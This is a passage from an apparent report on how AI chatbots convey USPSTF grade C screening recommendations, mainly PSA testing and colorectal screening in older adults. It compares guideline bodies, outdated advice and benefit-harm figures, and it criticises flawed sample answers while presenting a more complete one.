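| Grade C, no stated preference | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Grade C, no stated preference | +0.5 | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Grade C, patient strongly in favor | +0.5 | +3 | −1 | +2.5 |

A model's lean for or against a service doesn't affect its advice on the grade A recommendation, but it determines its advice on the grade C one unless the patient states a preference. Two people with the same risks could then get opposite advice from different chatbots, and neither would have reason to suspect it.

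Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six models about four close hospital decisions on which doctors vary, and the models disagreed on all four. On whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, three favored restarting before the patient went home and three favored waiting. Some of these older models also changed their answer in two runs out of five, so the advice a patient received could depend on chance as well as on the choice of model. The greater consistency that Chandak and colleagues found removes the element of chance, but it also means that everyone who uses a given model gets advice that leans the same way.

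A model that favors PSA testing would contradict the Task Force's rule against screening men who express no preference. The Task Force has no such rule for colorectal screening at ages 76 to 85, so a model that favors one choice there would be making a judgment that the Task Force left to clinicians. Whether a model should favor either choice for a grade C service is a separate question.

A slant in a chatbot's advice can affect the care people receive. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at a large Chinese hospital that offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline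 of 87 percent, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent. Only 17 percent of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on users are much larger, with a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing.

These patients were seeing a doctor about a health concern, not asking about prevention. If the same tendency carried over to grade C services, it would steer people away from aspirin and statins and toward PSA tests and colorectal screening. That pattern would not fit easily on Basu's scale, which runs from conservative to aggressive.

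Patients who have a preference may give it up if they are firmly advised otherwise. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* cites a study of men with prostate cancer in which the physician's recommendation influenced the choice of treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendations depended mainly on age and tissue findings, not on the patient's attitudes. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's advice influences patients as much as a physician's, but the trial in China suggests that it has some influence.

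### Labels for a model's values

One response is to tell users which way a model leans. The idea grew out of work such as that of Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024). *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* discusses a 14-year-old boy of short stature for whom growth hormone is a debatable treatment. GPT-4 would give a default recommendation, but users could steer it to take the view of the physician, the insurer or the parents. Yu and colleagues ask whose values the default reflects.

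The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard, one of Yu's coauthors, proposed a label for medical AI tools in 2026. Under this "Values In the Model" label, as *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes it, developers would disclose whether they had built the tool to take a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital paid for each procedure. Independent testers would run the tool on a large library of cases in which values conflict and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. The label might then state that the tool favors intervention or puts preventing harm above autonomy.

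Basu designed the four measures partly to supply data for such labels. A label with one overall score would hide the difference between GPT-5.2's default of 4 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, though each figure rests on a single answer. The label would also go out of date with new model versions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy about twice the share that GPT-5.2 did and reached a different majority recommendation on six of the 50 VALUEPRISM cases.

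For each of the eight grade C services, it would be useful to know what the model recommends when the patient states no preference, and how often that changes when the patient states one. A general statement such as "favors conservative management" would help little, because a cautious man might take it to mean either having a PSA test in case something is wrong or avoiding the treatment a test can lead to.

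A label also leaves readers to correct for the lean themselves. *Data over dialogue (2025)* argues that clinicians should explain to patients which values a medical AI system contains and how they affect its recommendations. It argues for this over feeding the patient's values into the system, partly because patients might come to believe that the system knows their values better than they do. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about aspirin has no clinician to explain the lean, so the chatbot's answer would have to include any disclosure.

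## Which guidance to give when bodies disagree or change their advice

A model can also lean for or against a service by choosing whose recommendation to repeat. On November 12 the American Cancer Society (2026), a charity that publishes its own screening guidelines, began recommending a PSA test every two years for men aged 50 to 69 at average risk. The Task Force gives the same test a grade C for men aged 55 to 69. A 60-year-old man who asks a model whether to have the test could now get either recommendation, each from a respected body.

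### Two recommendations for one blood test

The Society calls its new advice a "direct recommendation". The phrase marks the change from its 2010 guideline, in which it advised most men to decide with their clinician. Unlike a Task Force letter grade, the phrase does not rate the size of the benefit or the certainty behind it, so a model that reported the new advice as a B would be inventing a grade.

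USPSTF's *Clinical Summary* of the 2018 recommendation has only two age groups, 55 to 69 and 70 and over. The Society groups men by risk as well as age. Its high-risk group includes Black men, and other men who have a father, brother or son diagnosed before 65 or several such relatives diagnosed at any age.

| Man's age | Task Force (2018) | American Cancer Society (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49 | No grade | Yearly at high risk; every two years with one close relative diagnosed at 65 or older |
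| 50 to 54 | No grade | Every two years at average risk; yearly at high risk |
| 55 to 69 | C | Every two years at average risk; yearly at high risk |
| 70 to 74 | D | Individual decision about continuing |
| 75 and over | D | Not advised |

The Society has kept part of the older idea of informed choice, in that it wants clinicians to make sure a man understands the potential benefits, limitations and harms of screening before he starts. Both bodies therefore want a conversation, but they differ on what to do if the man still has no preference afterward. The Task Force's rule, which the journal *American Family Physician* reprinted in *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, is that clinicians should not screen him, whereas he would presumably have the test under the Society's guideline.

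The two also differ at ages 70 to 74, where the Task Force advises against the test and the Society leaves the decision to the individual. The Society's reason is that the balance of benefits and harms "remains uncertain", which is closer to the reason for an I statement than for a grade C. A model that treats every "individual decision" as a C would misreport the Society's advice.

The Society gives two reasons for the change: there is stronger evidence that PSA screening reduces deaths from prostate cancer and diagnoses of advanced disease, and doctors now handle a raised PSA differently. Further tests help decide who needs a biopsy, and men with slow-growing tumors can have active surveillance, which means regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment. Nield (2026), in *The American Cancer Society Just Issued New Guidelines For Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports that the Society also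 commissioned three outside teams to model how different starting ages and screening intervals would affect biopsies, lives saved and overdiagnosis, which is the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm.

In the Task Force's terms, the Society argues that the benefit is larger and the harms are smaller than they seemed. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from timing, since the Task Force voted in 2018 and could not use evidence from the following eight years. But the later date does not settle the disagreement, because the Task Force could accept every new figure and still find the net benefit small if its members gave more weight to impotence and incontinence than the Society's panel did.

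### What the critics object to

The day after the announcement, Otis Brawley and Ian Schonman of Johns Hopkins University published a critique in The Cancer Letter, *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026). Brawley was once the Society's chief medical and scientific officer. They point out that the Society had advised informed decisions for nearly 30 years, in line with the major professional organizations in the United States, Canada and Europe. They object in the subtitle that "many will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations".

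In a debate recorded for The Cancer Letter's *Otis Brawley and Ruth Etzioni debate new ACS prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026), Brawley accepted that someone could look at the current data and conclude that most men should have the test. He wants that decision made between a patient and a physician. He worries about mass screening rather than the test itself. He said studies have shown that mass screening does not save lives, and that some organizations had already taken the guideline as permission for it.

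Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician who helped write the guideline, replied that these concerns are about the "ecosystem" around it, meaning the advocates and news media that simplify what a guideline recommends. She has a point about the media. The opening paragraphs of CBS News' *Regular prostate cancer screening recommended under new American Cancer Society guidelines* give the ages and intervals but omit the clinician's duty to make sure the man understands. Nield's longer article also omits this duty.

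Her distinction is fair to the guideline, but it offers chatbot designers little reassurance, because a chatbot is part of that ecosystem. If a model tells a 60-year-old to get tested every two years and says nothing more, it leaves out the qualifications in the Society's advice, much as it might leave out those in a grade C recommendation.

The two sides are also closer than the dispute suggests. In The Cancer Letter's *Co-authors explain why ACS strengthened prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026), Etzioni, Richard Hoffman and Andrew Wolf argue that new evidence and technologies allow screening that limits harm and keeps the benefit. That argument depends on what happens after the blood test. Brawley's complaint is more or less that half of the Society's case does not apply to a man who has his blood drawn at a community event if nobody arranges the further tests or the surveillance.

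### Whether the Task Force's grade is current

The 2018 grade is still the Task Force's most recent on PSA testing, although the Task Force has marked the recommendation as under revision. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed eight new members to the sixteen-seat panel that is revising it.

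The new panel met on November 19 and 20, in the first meeting to take up recommendations since March 2025, according to AcademyHealth (2026), in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*. AcademyHealth, an organization for health services researchers, lists three recommendations on the agenda: cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and perinatal depression. The previous panel had drafted all three. PSA testing was not on the list, so its grade C stayed in place. Members also heard a review of lifestyle counseling for cardiovascular disease, and the reviewers acknowledged that the effects were small. Small effects are typical of a grade C, which counseling on diet and physical activity already has for some adults. There was also a push to finish paused topics quickly, so some grades could change sooner than the last two years would suggest.

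AcademyHealth, citing the Washington Post, reports that some members at the meeting also accused Department of Health and Human Services officials of editing the cervical cancer recommendation, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. The members asked if the public could comment on the text again, and heard in reply that the changes were editorial. They disagreed, and one warned that political edits could make the Task Force lose its perceived independence. AcademyHealth notes that the public cannot judge the edits without seeing both the original and final texts.

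None of this affects the eight existing grade C recommendations, which earlier panels issued, but it could affect the next version of the prostate cancer statement. The 2018 text lists race and ethnicity among the factors patients and clinicians should consider, and Black men die of prostate cancer at nearly twice the rate of White men. If officials removed the references to race and ethnicity, the grade might stay a C while clinicians lost part of the guidance on whom to select.

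### Mammograms for women in their forties

A C grade can become outdated, as it did for breast screening. In 2016 the Task Force gave a C to mammograms every two years for women aged 40 to 49. In April 2024 it replaced that with a B for all women aged 40 to 74, after newer data showed breast cancer becoming more common among women in their forties. Under the new grade, clinicians should offer the test to a 45-year-old woman, for whom screening had previously been an individual decision.

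Her insurance coverage did not change with the grade, because Congress had separated the two. In 2002 the Task Force had given a B to mammograms from age 40. It lowered the grade to a C for women in their forties in November 2009, while Congress was debating the Affordable Care Act. After the change caused an outcry, Congress wrote into the act that insurers should disregard the breast screening recommendations issued "in or around November 2009", which left the B from 2002 as the standard for coverage.

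The clause applied only to the 2009 recommendations, so it would not have covered a new grade C. In December 2015, shortly before the 2016 statement appeared, Congress passed a separate moratorium, later extended, that kept the 2002 version in force for coverage. In 2020, therefore, a mammogram for a 45-year-old woman had a grade C, but most private plans had to cover it without charge. A model that inferred either the grade or the coverage from the other would have been wrong.

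The timing also affects one of the few tests on actual grade C recommendations. ChatGPT's answer to Nickel and colleagues about breast screening at 45 was fully correct in March 2024, but weeks later the Task Force raised the grade from C to B. The same answer would now understate the recommendation.

### How models come to repeat superseded advice

A language model whose training text ends before November 12, 2026 cannot have learned the Society's new guideline from that text. Even a model trained a little later may have been trained on far more text about the older advice, because more has usually been written about an old recommendation than about one that has just replaced it. For mammography, the training text would include about 15 years of argument over the C grade and much less about the B grade.

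Web search helps, but old pages stay online and many of them look current. In *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (2026), dated September 1, the American Cancer Society encourages men to talk with their doctor about whether screening is right for them. The Society changed that position ten weeks later. A comparison of guidelines by UroToday (2026) gives the Society's retesting interval as one to two years, which comes from the guideline the Society has since replaced. A model that trusted any page from 2026 could repeat either piece of outdated advice. Armstrong's summary of the 2010 guideline, *ACS Recommendations on Prostate Cancer Screening* (2010), is also easy to find, but its date shows that it is old.

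A model can also adopt new guidance too early, by reporting a draft as final. The Task Force published its draft grade B recommendation for mammography in May 2023, nearly a year before the final version, and a model could have made this mistake during that time. The same could happen with PSA testing once a new draft appears.

An outdated answer is hard to recognize because it resembles the other errors. A model that still applies the 2016 grade to a 45-year-old will call a mammogram a personal decision, which looks like hedging. One that applies the Task Force's 2012 grade D for PSA testing to a 60-year-old will advise against the test, which looks like flattening. Outdated answers need a different remedy, because telling a model to be more definite will not correct the grade it applies.

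The tests described so far cannot show how often models give outdated recommendations. They compare answers with only one set of recommendations, so an answer that was correct five years ago counts as a mismatch like any other. A rater as lenient as Johnson and Gaissmaier's might even accept an outdated C about mammograms as matching the current B. Researchers could learn more from their existing data by checking each wrong answer against the previous version of the recommendation.

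### Three policies for a model

Suppose a 60-year-old man at average risk asks a model about a PSA test and has not said what he wants. A developer could have the model follow one body's guidance, report that the bodies disagree, or weigh the evidence itself.

If the model follows the Task Force, it tells a man asking about PSA testing that the choice is his and that the average benefit is small. The best argument for this policy is that the Task Force grades every preventive service on one scale. He can compare the C for his PSA test with the A for colorectal screening at his age, which he could not do if the PSA advice came from the American Cancer Society instead. Testers also get a single answer to check against. Following the Task Force means recommending less screening than the Society in some cases and more in others. The Society now favors PSA testing more than the Task Force does,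 but its 2015 breast guideline left mammograms at 40 to 44 to each woman's choice, while the Task Force now recommends them.

A model that follows one body's guidance is also affected by that body's delays and any trouble in its process. The Task Force's recommendation for this man is eight years old. He may well have heard the Society's advice on the news, and if the model doesn't mention it, he can't tell whether the model's answer reflects a disagreement or is merely out of date.

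Reporting the disagreement solves that problem. It also tells him something useful, because the decision is often close when careful panels reach different conclusions. *Prostate Cancer Screening and Treatment*, a recent article for family physicians, similarly says that the differences among guidelines underscore the need for shared decision-making.

Applied mechanically, though, this policy would bring back the uniform hedging that makes most services sound like a grade C, because at least one body disagrees about nearly every service. UroToday compares six American organizations' guidance on PSA testing and finds that they vary "drastically" on when to start. A model that recited all six would leave the man no better able to decide. It could also create a false balance by presenting an old recommendation beside a new one as if both panels had looked at the same trials. Disagreement is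 a good reason for shared decision-making when panels value the outcomes differently, but a poor one when one panel has not yet met to update its advice.

The case for letting the model weigh the evidence is speed. The Task Force takes years to revise a recommendation, and the recent gap between its meetings made the wait longer. A model could read a new trial the day it appears and adjust the estimate to the man's age and family history. Models have judged evidence poorly when given only a bare claim or a question, but those tests are weak evidence of how well a current model could judge the full trials.

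Net benefit is partly a judgment about values, so the main objection would remain even if models read the evidence better. The Task Force's members make that judgment by vote, after public comment. A model would make it using whatever value weights it learned in training, and Chandak and colleagues found that these differ widely between models. Two chatbots could read the same trials correctly and still, in effect, give the same test different grades, one a B and the other a C.

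For Americans asking about prevention, it seems best for the model to start from the Task Force's grade and give its year. It would add another major body's advice only when that advice would change what the person should do, and it would explain why the two bodies differ. It would use its own reading of newer evidence in that explanation, but would not present its conclusion as a grade. The 60-year-old would then hear that the Task Force left the choice to him in 2018, and that the Society has recommended regular testing since November 2026, citing later evidence and safer follow-up. A man of 77 would hear only that screening is not advised at his age, because the two bodies agree on that.

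## What a faithful answer would say

A 60-year-old man who learns only that the Task Force left the PSA decision to him in 2018 doesn't know enough to decide. He also needs to know how likely the test is to help him, what it might lead to, and which facts about himself matter. The definition of grade C is a good guide to what else a model should tell him, because almost every phrase in it points to something specific he needs to know.

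### From the definition to the answer

The answer should name the Task Force, the year, and the group the grade covers, which here is men aged 55 to 69 without symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of prostate cancer.

The answer also needs to include both the Task Force's judgment that the net benefit is small and how certain it is of that judgment. Without the certainty, a patient may think the experts are guessing. A patient told only that the certainty is moderate may take the C for a sign of weak evidence.

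Calling a benefit "small" doesn't tell patients enough to weigh it against a side effect. Under the USPSTF procedure manual, members judging the size of a benefit give more weight to absolute reductions in risk than to relative ones. They also give more weight to outcomes that patients can feel or care about, such as pain or death, than to intermediate ones such as a test result. An answer for patients can do the same by giving benefits and harms as counts per 1,000 people over a stated number of years, starting with deaths and lasting side effects.

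The other parts come from the words "professional judgment and patient preferences". A clinician with good judgment knows which circumstances favor the service and which weigh against it, so the answer should explain both. Only the man can say what he prefers, so the answer should include a question about what he values. Because the service is right for some people and not others, the answer should end with a conclusion that depends on his reply.

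### The figures for a 60-year-old man

The 2018 USPSTF statement ends with estimates of what happens to 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 after an invitation to PSA screening. The main ones are:

| Outcome | Men per 1,000 invited |
|---|---|
| At least one positive PSA result | 240 |
| One or more biopsies | 220 |
| Hospital stay for a biopsy complication | 2 |
| Diagnosis of prostate cancer | 100 |
| Surgery or radiation, at once or after a period of surveillance | 80 |
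| Sexual dysfunction after treatment | 50 |
| Urinary incontinence after treatment | 15 |
| Death from prostate cancer despite screening | 5 |
| Cancer that would have spread, avoided | 3 |
| Death from prostate cancer, avoided | 1.3 |

The benefit figures come from the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer and cover roughly 13 years. The trial's centers offered repeat tests every two to seven years, so the figures describe regular testing, and a man who asks about "a PSA test" needs to know that. A British trial that invited men for a single test found no significant difference in prostate cancer deaths after ten years.

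Only one of the three large trials, the European one, found fewer deaths, which helps explain the Task Force's moderate certainty. The American trial found no difference, but an estimated 78 percent of the men in its comparison group also had a PSA test during the screening years, so it could easily have missed a benefit. In the British trial, only about a third of the invited men had a valid test.

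The counts also cover all invited men, including some who were never screened. According to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, 28 percent of the men screened in the European trial had at least one positive result, compared with 24 percent of invited men in the table. A man who keeps up with the tests probably has a slightly higher chance of both benefit and harm than the counts indicate.

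A more serious problem is that the table lists a difference beside a total. The 1.3 deaths avoided are the difference between men who were invited to screening and men who were not. The 50 cases of sexual dysfunction are all the cases expected among treated men, including those who would have developed it anyway. The share caused by treatment can be estimated from the Task Force's own evidence review, in which there was one extra case of lasting erectile dysfunction for every 2.7 men who had surgery instead of conservative management, and one for every 7 who had radiation. If all 80 treated men had surgery, there would be about 30 extra cases (80 ÷ 2.7); if all 80 had radiation, there would be about 11 (80 ÷ 7).

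Even those cases are not all due to screening, because some of the men would have been diagnosed and treated without it. The share of American men with low-risk cancer who chose active surveillance also rose, from about 10 percent in 2005–2009 to 40 percent in 2010–2013. But half of the men in the table who start with surveillance later have surgery or radiation, so surveillance often only postpones treatment.

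The European trial has since reported a much longer follow-up. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, followed 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 for a median of 23 years:

| Median follow-up | Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | Men invited per death prevented | Deaths prevented per 1,000 invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 21% | 781 | 1.3 |
| 16 years | About 20% | 628 | 1.6 |
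| 23 years | 13% | 456 | 2.2 |

The number of deaths prevented grew even though the relative reduction shrank, because many more men in both groups had died of prostate cancer by 23 years. A model that quotes only percentages would make the newer result look worse than the old one. The 95 percent confidence interval at 23 years is 1.0 to 3.4 deaths prevented per 1,000, so the benefit is small even at the upper end.

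The follow-up also changes the estimate of overdiagnosis. In a patient infographic, the USPSTF estimates that 20 to 50 of the 100 men with cancer have a cancer that would never have harmed them. At 23 years, the screening group had 27 more diagnoses per 1,000 men than the control group. In Urology Times' *ERSPC 23-year data reinforce need for risk-based PSA screening* (2025), Monique Roobol, the trial's lead author, attributes about half of that excess, or 13 to 14 men per 1,000, to overdiagnosis. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from method, since the excess shrinks as unscreened men are diagnosed. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, an analysis of the British trial, identifies age as the main driver of overdiagnosis, so a man of 60 probably has a lower risk of it than a man of 69.

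The trial could not have detected the expected effect of screening on deaths from all causes, a reduction of 0.22 percentage points. By 23 years, 49 percent of the men in each group had died of something other than prostate cancer. With so many deaths, chance alone would typically move the gap between the groups by about a quarter of a point, which is as large as the expected benefit. Skeptics of the test often point out that screening did not reduce overall deaths, but this result is little evidence either way.

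These figures show why the Task Force makes the net benefit depend on each man's values. Suppose a man cares only about dying of prostate cancer and about lasting erectile dysfunction. If testing prevents D deaths and causes H cases of dysfunction per 1,000 men, it is worthwhile for him when

v × D > H

where v is how many times worse he considers the death. With the Task Force's table, v has to exceed about 38 (50 ÷ 1.3). With the 23-year benefit and only the dysfunction that treatment causes, it has to exceed about 14 if every treated man has surgery (30 ÷ 2.2) and about 5 if every man has radiation (11 ÷ 2.2). These ratios mix different follow-up periods and ignore every other outcome, so they are only rough. Still, a man who thinks the death 20 times worse would decline on the first set of figures and accept on the others. The choice of figures can matter as much as his values, which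 is why a model should describe them accurately.

### Four answers to the same question

Suppose the man writes that he is 60 and at average risk, and asks whether he should have a PSA test. A model that flattens the grade to a yes might reply:

> Yes, men aged 55 to 69 should have a PSA test, because it can find prostate cancer early, when treatment works best. Screening cuts deaths from the disease by 13 percent. You can ask your doctor to add it to your next blood test.

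One that flattens it to a no might reply:

> No, experts don't recommend routine PSA testing for men without symptoms. Most positive results are false alarms, and treatment can cause impotence and incontinence. It's a good idea to see your doctor if you notice symptoms.

A vague reply would be:

> Prostate screening is a personal decision. The PSA test has potential benefits and risks, and guidelines differ. Your age, family history and overall health matter, and your doctor can help you decide what is right for you.

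A faithful reply could read:

> Whether to have a PSA test depends on how you weigh a small benefit against some fairly common harms. In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force gave testing a grade C for men aged 55 to 69, which means it is moderately certain that the benefit is small and leaves the choice to each man. (The American Cancer Society has recommended regular testing since November 2026.) If 1,000 men are offered testing every few years, over about 13 years it saves about 1 of them from dying of prostate cancer and 3 from cancer that spreads. By 23 years it has saved about 2 from dying of it. About 240 of the men get a positive result, 100 learn they have cancer, some of which would never have caused trouble, and 80 have surgery or radiation. After treatment, about 50 have sexual problems and 15 leak urine, though some would have had these problems anyway. Testing may help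 you more if you are Black, or if your father, brother or son had prostate cancer, especially if it spread or killed him. It makes less sense if you have another serious illness, and none if you wouldn't accept treatment. Testing is a reasonable choice if missing a small chance to avoid dying of prostate cancer would bother you more than living with side effects from treating a cancer that might never have harmed you. In that case, it's worth asking your doctor about active surveillance before you start. If the side effects would bother you more, it is reasonable to skip the test. If you still have no preference, the Task Force advises against having it.

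The four replies keep very different amounts of the recommendation:

| Part of the recommendation | Yes | No | Vague | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it and when | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Whom it covers | Kept | Age range lost | Lost | Kept |
| Small benefit, moderate certainty | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Benefits as counts over a period | Percentage only | Lost | Mentioned | Kept |
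| Harms as counts over a period | Lost | Named | Mentioned | Kept |
| What tips the choice | Lost | Lost | Named without a direction | Kept |
| Question about values | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Conclusion that depends on the reply | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |

The 13 percent in the first reply is accurate. But the man can't tell from it that his risk of dying of prostate cancer over 23 years would fall only from about 16 in 1,000 to 14, based on the rates NEJM Clinician gives for the two groups. The second reply is right that most positive results are false alarms, but it misleads him, mainly by leaving out the benefit.

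The vague reply contains nothing false and resembles some official advice. The CDC flyer *Prostate Cancer. I'd Rather Know the Facts* calls screening a "personal choice" and advises men to think about the pros and cons, then talk to their doctor. But the flyer also names the Task Force and the age range, so it is more specific than the vague reply.

The faithful reply repeats the risk factors although the man has described himself as being at average risk, because he may not know what counts. Its main weakness is its length. Many people won't read several paragraphs on a phone, and a developer may want a shorter first message. The essentials still fit into one:

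> The Task Force leaves this decision to you because the average benefit is small. Of 1,000 men offered regular testing, about 1 avoids dying of prostate cancer over 13 years, while about 50 have sexual problems after treatment, some of which would have happened anyway. Which matters more to you?

The model can add the date, the risk factors and the conclusion once he replies. That version is only slightly longer than the vague one, so saving space is a weak reason to be vague.

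### Colorectal screening at 78

The same parts apply to a 78-year-old who asks about colorectal screening, which is also a grade C service at that age. But while the choice about a PSA test at 60 depends mostly on the man's values, here the model first needs information about the person's health, life expectancy and past screening.

Doctors' cancer screening advice already depends heavily on the patient's health. *Factors Influencing Primary Care Practitioners' Cancer Screening Recommendations for Older Adults* (Smith, Dodd and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies, nearly all American. In one of them, 95 percent of Veterans Affairs clinicians would screen a 75-year-old with no other illness, 61 percent would screen one with moderate heart failure, and 15 percent would screen one with severe heart failure. Thirty-nine percent would screen a healthy 85-year-old, so severe heart failure lowered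 the figure more than ten extra years of age did.

Life expectancy explains much of this, because the benefit of finding a cancer early takes years to appear, while the risks of the test are immediate. The American Cancer Society (2026) likewise recommends colorectal screening through age 75 only for people who can expect to live more than ten years. Yet in another study in the review, two thirds of clinicians said life expectancy was difficult to estimate. A model would do better to ask about heart disease, lung disease and daily activities, and leave the estimate to a clinician who knows the patient, than to tell somebody how many years they have left.

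Past screening is easier to ask about, though it is also easy to overlook. Most of the Veterans Affairs clinicians would have recommended screening a 75-year-old who had undergone a colonoscopy or similar examination within the past five or ten years, although the Task Force expects little gain for people who are up to date with screening.

The model should therefore tell a healthy 78-year-old woman who has never been screened for colorectal cancer that she is among the people her age most likely to benefit, and that screening is well worth considering. It should tell a woman of the same age who has severe heart failure, or who had a normal colonoscopy at 72, that she probably has little to gain. In cases between these, the woman can decide based on how she feels about the test. If she has no preference, the model should not apply the PSA rule for men who express none.

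### Whether the answer should lean

The faithful reply about the PSA test gives the man more than facts, since it includes advice for each possible answer to its question. Some would object that the reply should stop at the question. They might argue that the Task Force left the decision to him, so the model should give him the information and let him decide.

One reason for this view is autonomy. If the net benefit depends on how a man weighs the outcomes, anyone who gives him a verdict has replaced his weights with their own. Another reason is that a recommendation may influence his choice. *Associations of Content and Context of Communication with Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* found that men who talked with a clinician and received a recommendation were more likely to have the test than men who had no such conversation. The recommendation may not have caused the difference, since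 a man who already wants the test may raise the subject himself. But models lean one way by default, and a popular model could push a very large number of men in the same direction.

One argument for giving advice is that the man asked whether he *should* have the test. He might not have needed to ask if he could decide by himself from figures like 2 deaths and 50 cases of sexual dysfunction. A longer list of pros and cons gives him more to weigh without helping him weigh it. Even experts can be torn. In Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, a doctor takes the 23-year results as a reason to pass on screening, but accepts that a "maximizer" might choose differently. The doctor had first refused the test and later had it "in a recent moment of weakness".

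A list of facts is also less neutral than it looks. The headline of ecancer's *Long-term European study confirms PSA screening saves lives* (2025) and Sensible Medicine's remark that 499 out of 500 men get no benefit from the invitation describe the same trial. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's infographic gives counts close to the American ones, with 1 death avoided and 102 diagnoses per 1,000 men, but its headline is that the harms "greatly outweigh the benefits". A faithful answer therefore has to do more than list the numbers, and the order in which a model lists them may already favor one side.

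Many doctors solve the problem by asking first and advising afterward. Smith and colleagues describe a survey of 276 American physicians about colorectal screening in older patients:

| Patient's health | Would screen | Would advise against | Would ask the patient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 47% | 8% | 45% |
| Fair | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Poor | 8% | 66% | 26% |

Of the doctors who said they would ask about preferences first, 94 to 98 percent said they would then make a specific recommendation instead of leaving the patient to decide alone. Most of these doctors therefore consider asking about preferences compatible with giving advice. The survey doesn't show that patients were better off.

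Leaving the decision to the patient can also be a way to avoid a judgment. In a small study of 50 resident physicians, also in the review, those who were unsure whether a 75-year-old would benefit from colorectal screening had about three times the odds of letting the patient decide. Smith and colleagues rate that study as having a high risk of bias, so it is only weak evidence. If the finding is right, some physicians who appear to be respecting a patient's preferences are actually unsure about the evidence, which the patient can't resolve for them.

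In *Prediction-Augmented Shared Decision-Making and Lung Cancer Screening Uptake*, Caverly, Wiener and colleagues (2024) studied a decision tool that varied the strength of its advice according to the patient's expected benefit from screening. The study covered six Veterans Affairs sites and 9,904 eligible patients. The tool estimated a patient's risk of lung cancer from details such as age and smoking history. If the expected benefit was high, it prompted the clinician to encourage screening more strongly. If the benefit was intermediate, because the cancer risk was lower or the patient was likely to die of something else, the decision was supposed to depend on the patient's preference.

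Before the tool was introduced, patients with a high expected benefit were no more likely to be screened than those with an intermediate expected benefit. By the last month of the study, their estimated chance of being screened was 24.8 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for the intermediate group. Screening rose in both groups, so stronger advice for some patients did not reduce screening among the rest.

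This was not a randomized trial, and other programs at the same sites may explain the overall rise, though they are less likely to explain the gap between the groups. Caverly and colleagues also could not track whether anyone had used the tool for a particular patient. They measured whether people had the scan, which doesn't show whether those in the middle group chose what suited them. Lung screening is also not one of the eight grade C services. Still, the design fits grade C well. It supports firmer advice when a clinical fact shifts the balance of benefits and harms, as for the healthy 78-year-old who has never had screening, and asking before advising for a 60-year-old at average risk.

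On balance, a conditional suggestion seems better than strict neutrality. The model offers a suggestion for each set of priorities, and the man can recognize which set is his. He can then check the reasoning, which he couldn't do if he were given only a verdict. He can also ignore the suggestion or ask for the facts alone.

Another reason not to be strictly neutral about the PSA test, and probably the decisive one, is that neutrality would leave out the Task Force's rule against screening men who express no preference. That rule applies only once a man understands the choice, so a model can't use it to advise against screening someone who has only asked a question and hasn't yet seen the figures.

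A tentative suggestion based on a man's values can still be wrong if the model misinterprets them. If he writes "I'd rather know," he may want the test, or he may not realize that it can find cancers that would never have harmed him. The model should restate his preferences so he can correct any misunderstanding, and it should mention overdiagnosis again before suggesting the test. His preferences may also change as he gets older, and the Task Force suggests that clinicians revisit the decision regularly.

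### What patients hear now

Few men seem to get anything like the faithful reply from a clinician. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening According to Health Professional Counseling and Age* reports that only 42.7 percent of the American men surveyed had ever talked with a health professional about the benefits or harms of PSA testing. That figure includes men who heard about only one of the two, so the share who heard about both can't be higher. The survey also included men as young as 40, and the Task Force's grade C covers only some of the men surveyed. *Influence of life expectancy on shared decision-making for prostate cancer screening* uses a better measure, which counts a discussion as complete only if the man remembers hearing about both advantages and disadvantages.

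Doctors' own reports are not much more encouraging. *Urologists’ and general practitioners’ knowledge, beliefs and practice*, a review of surveys from several countries, finds that about half of general practitioners practice shared decision-making about the test. In one survey, 61 percent discussed what an abnormal result would mean, but only 20 percent discussed treatment before ordering the test. That is a large omission, because both the benefit and the harms of impotence and incontinence come from treatment.

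*Limited Evidence of Shared Decision Making for Prostate Cancer Screening* analyzes recordings of only 13 primary care visits by Black men with five clinicians. The clinicians recommended screening to 12 of the men and directly asked only 3 about their preferences. By the end of their visits, 11 men planned to have some form of screening. Six of the 13 were younger than 55, so the grade C recommendation did not cover them. The clinicians also had a reason to favor testing, because Black men have a higher risk of dying of prostate cancer, but they could not infer a particular man's preferences from that risk.

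Advice to older adults also depends on factors unrelated to the patient. In a survey that Smith and colleagues describe, 84 percent of clinicians who received reminders about breast screening recommended mammograms to women over 75, compared with 65 percent of those who received none. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but reminders that don't account for a woman's health could well lead clinicians to recommend mammograms without considering it.

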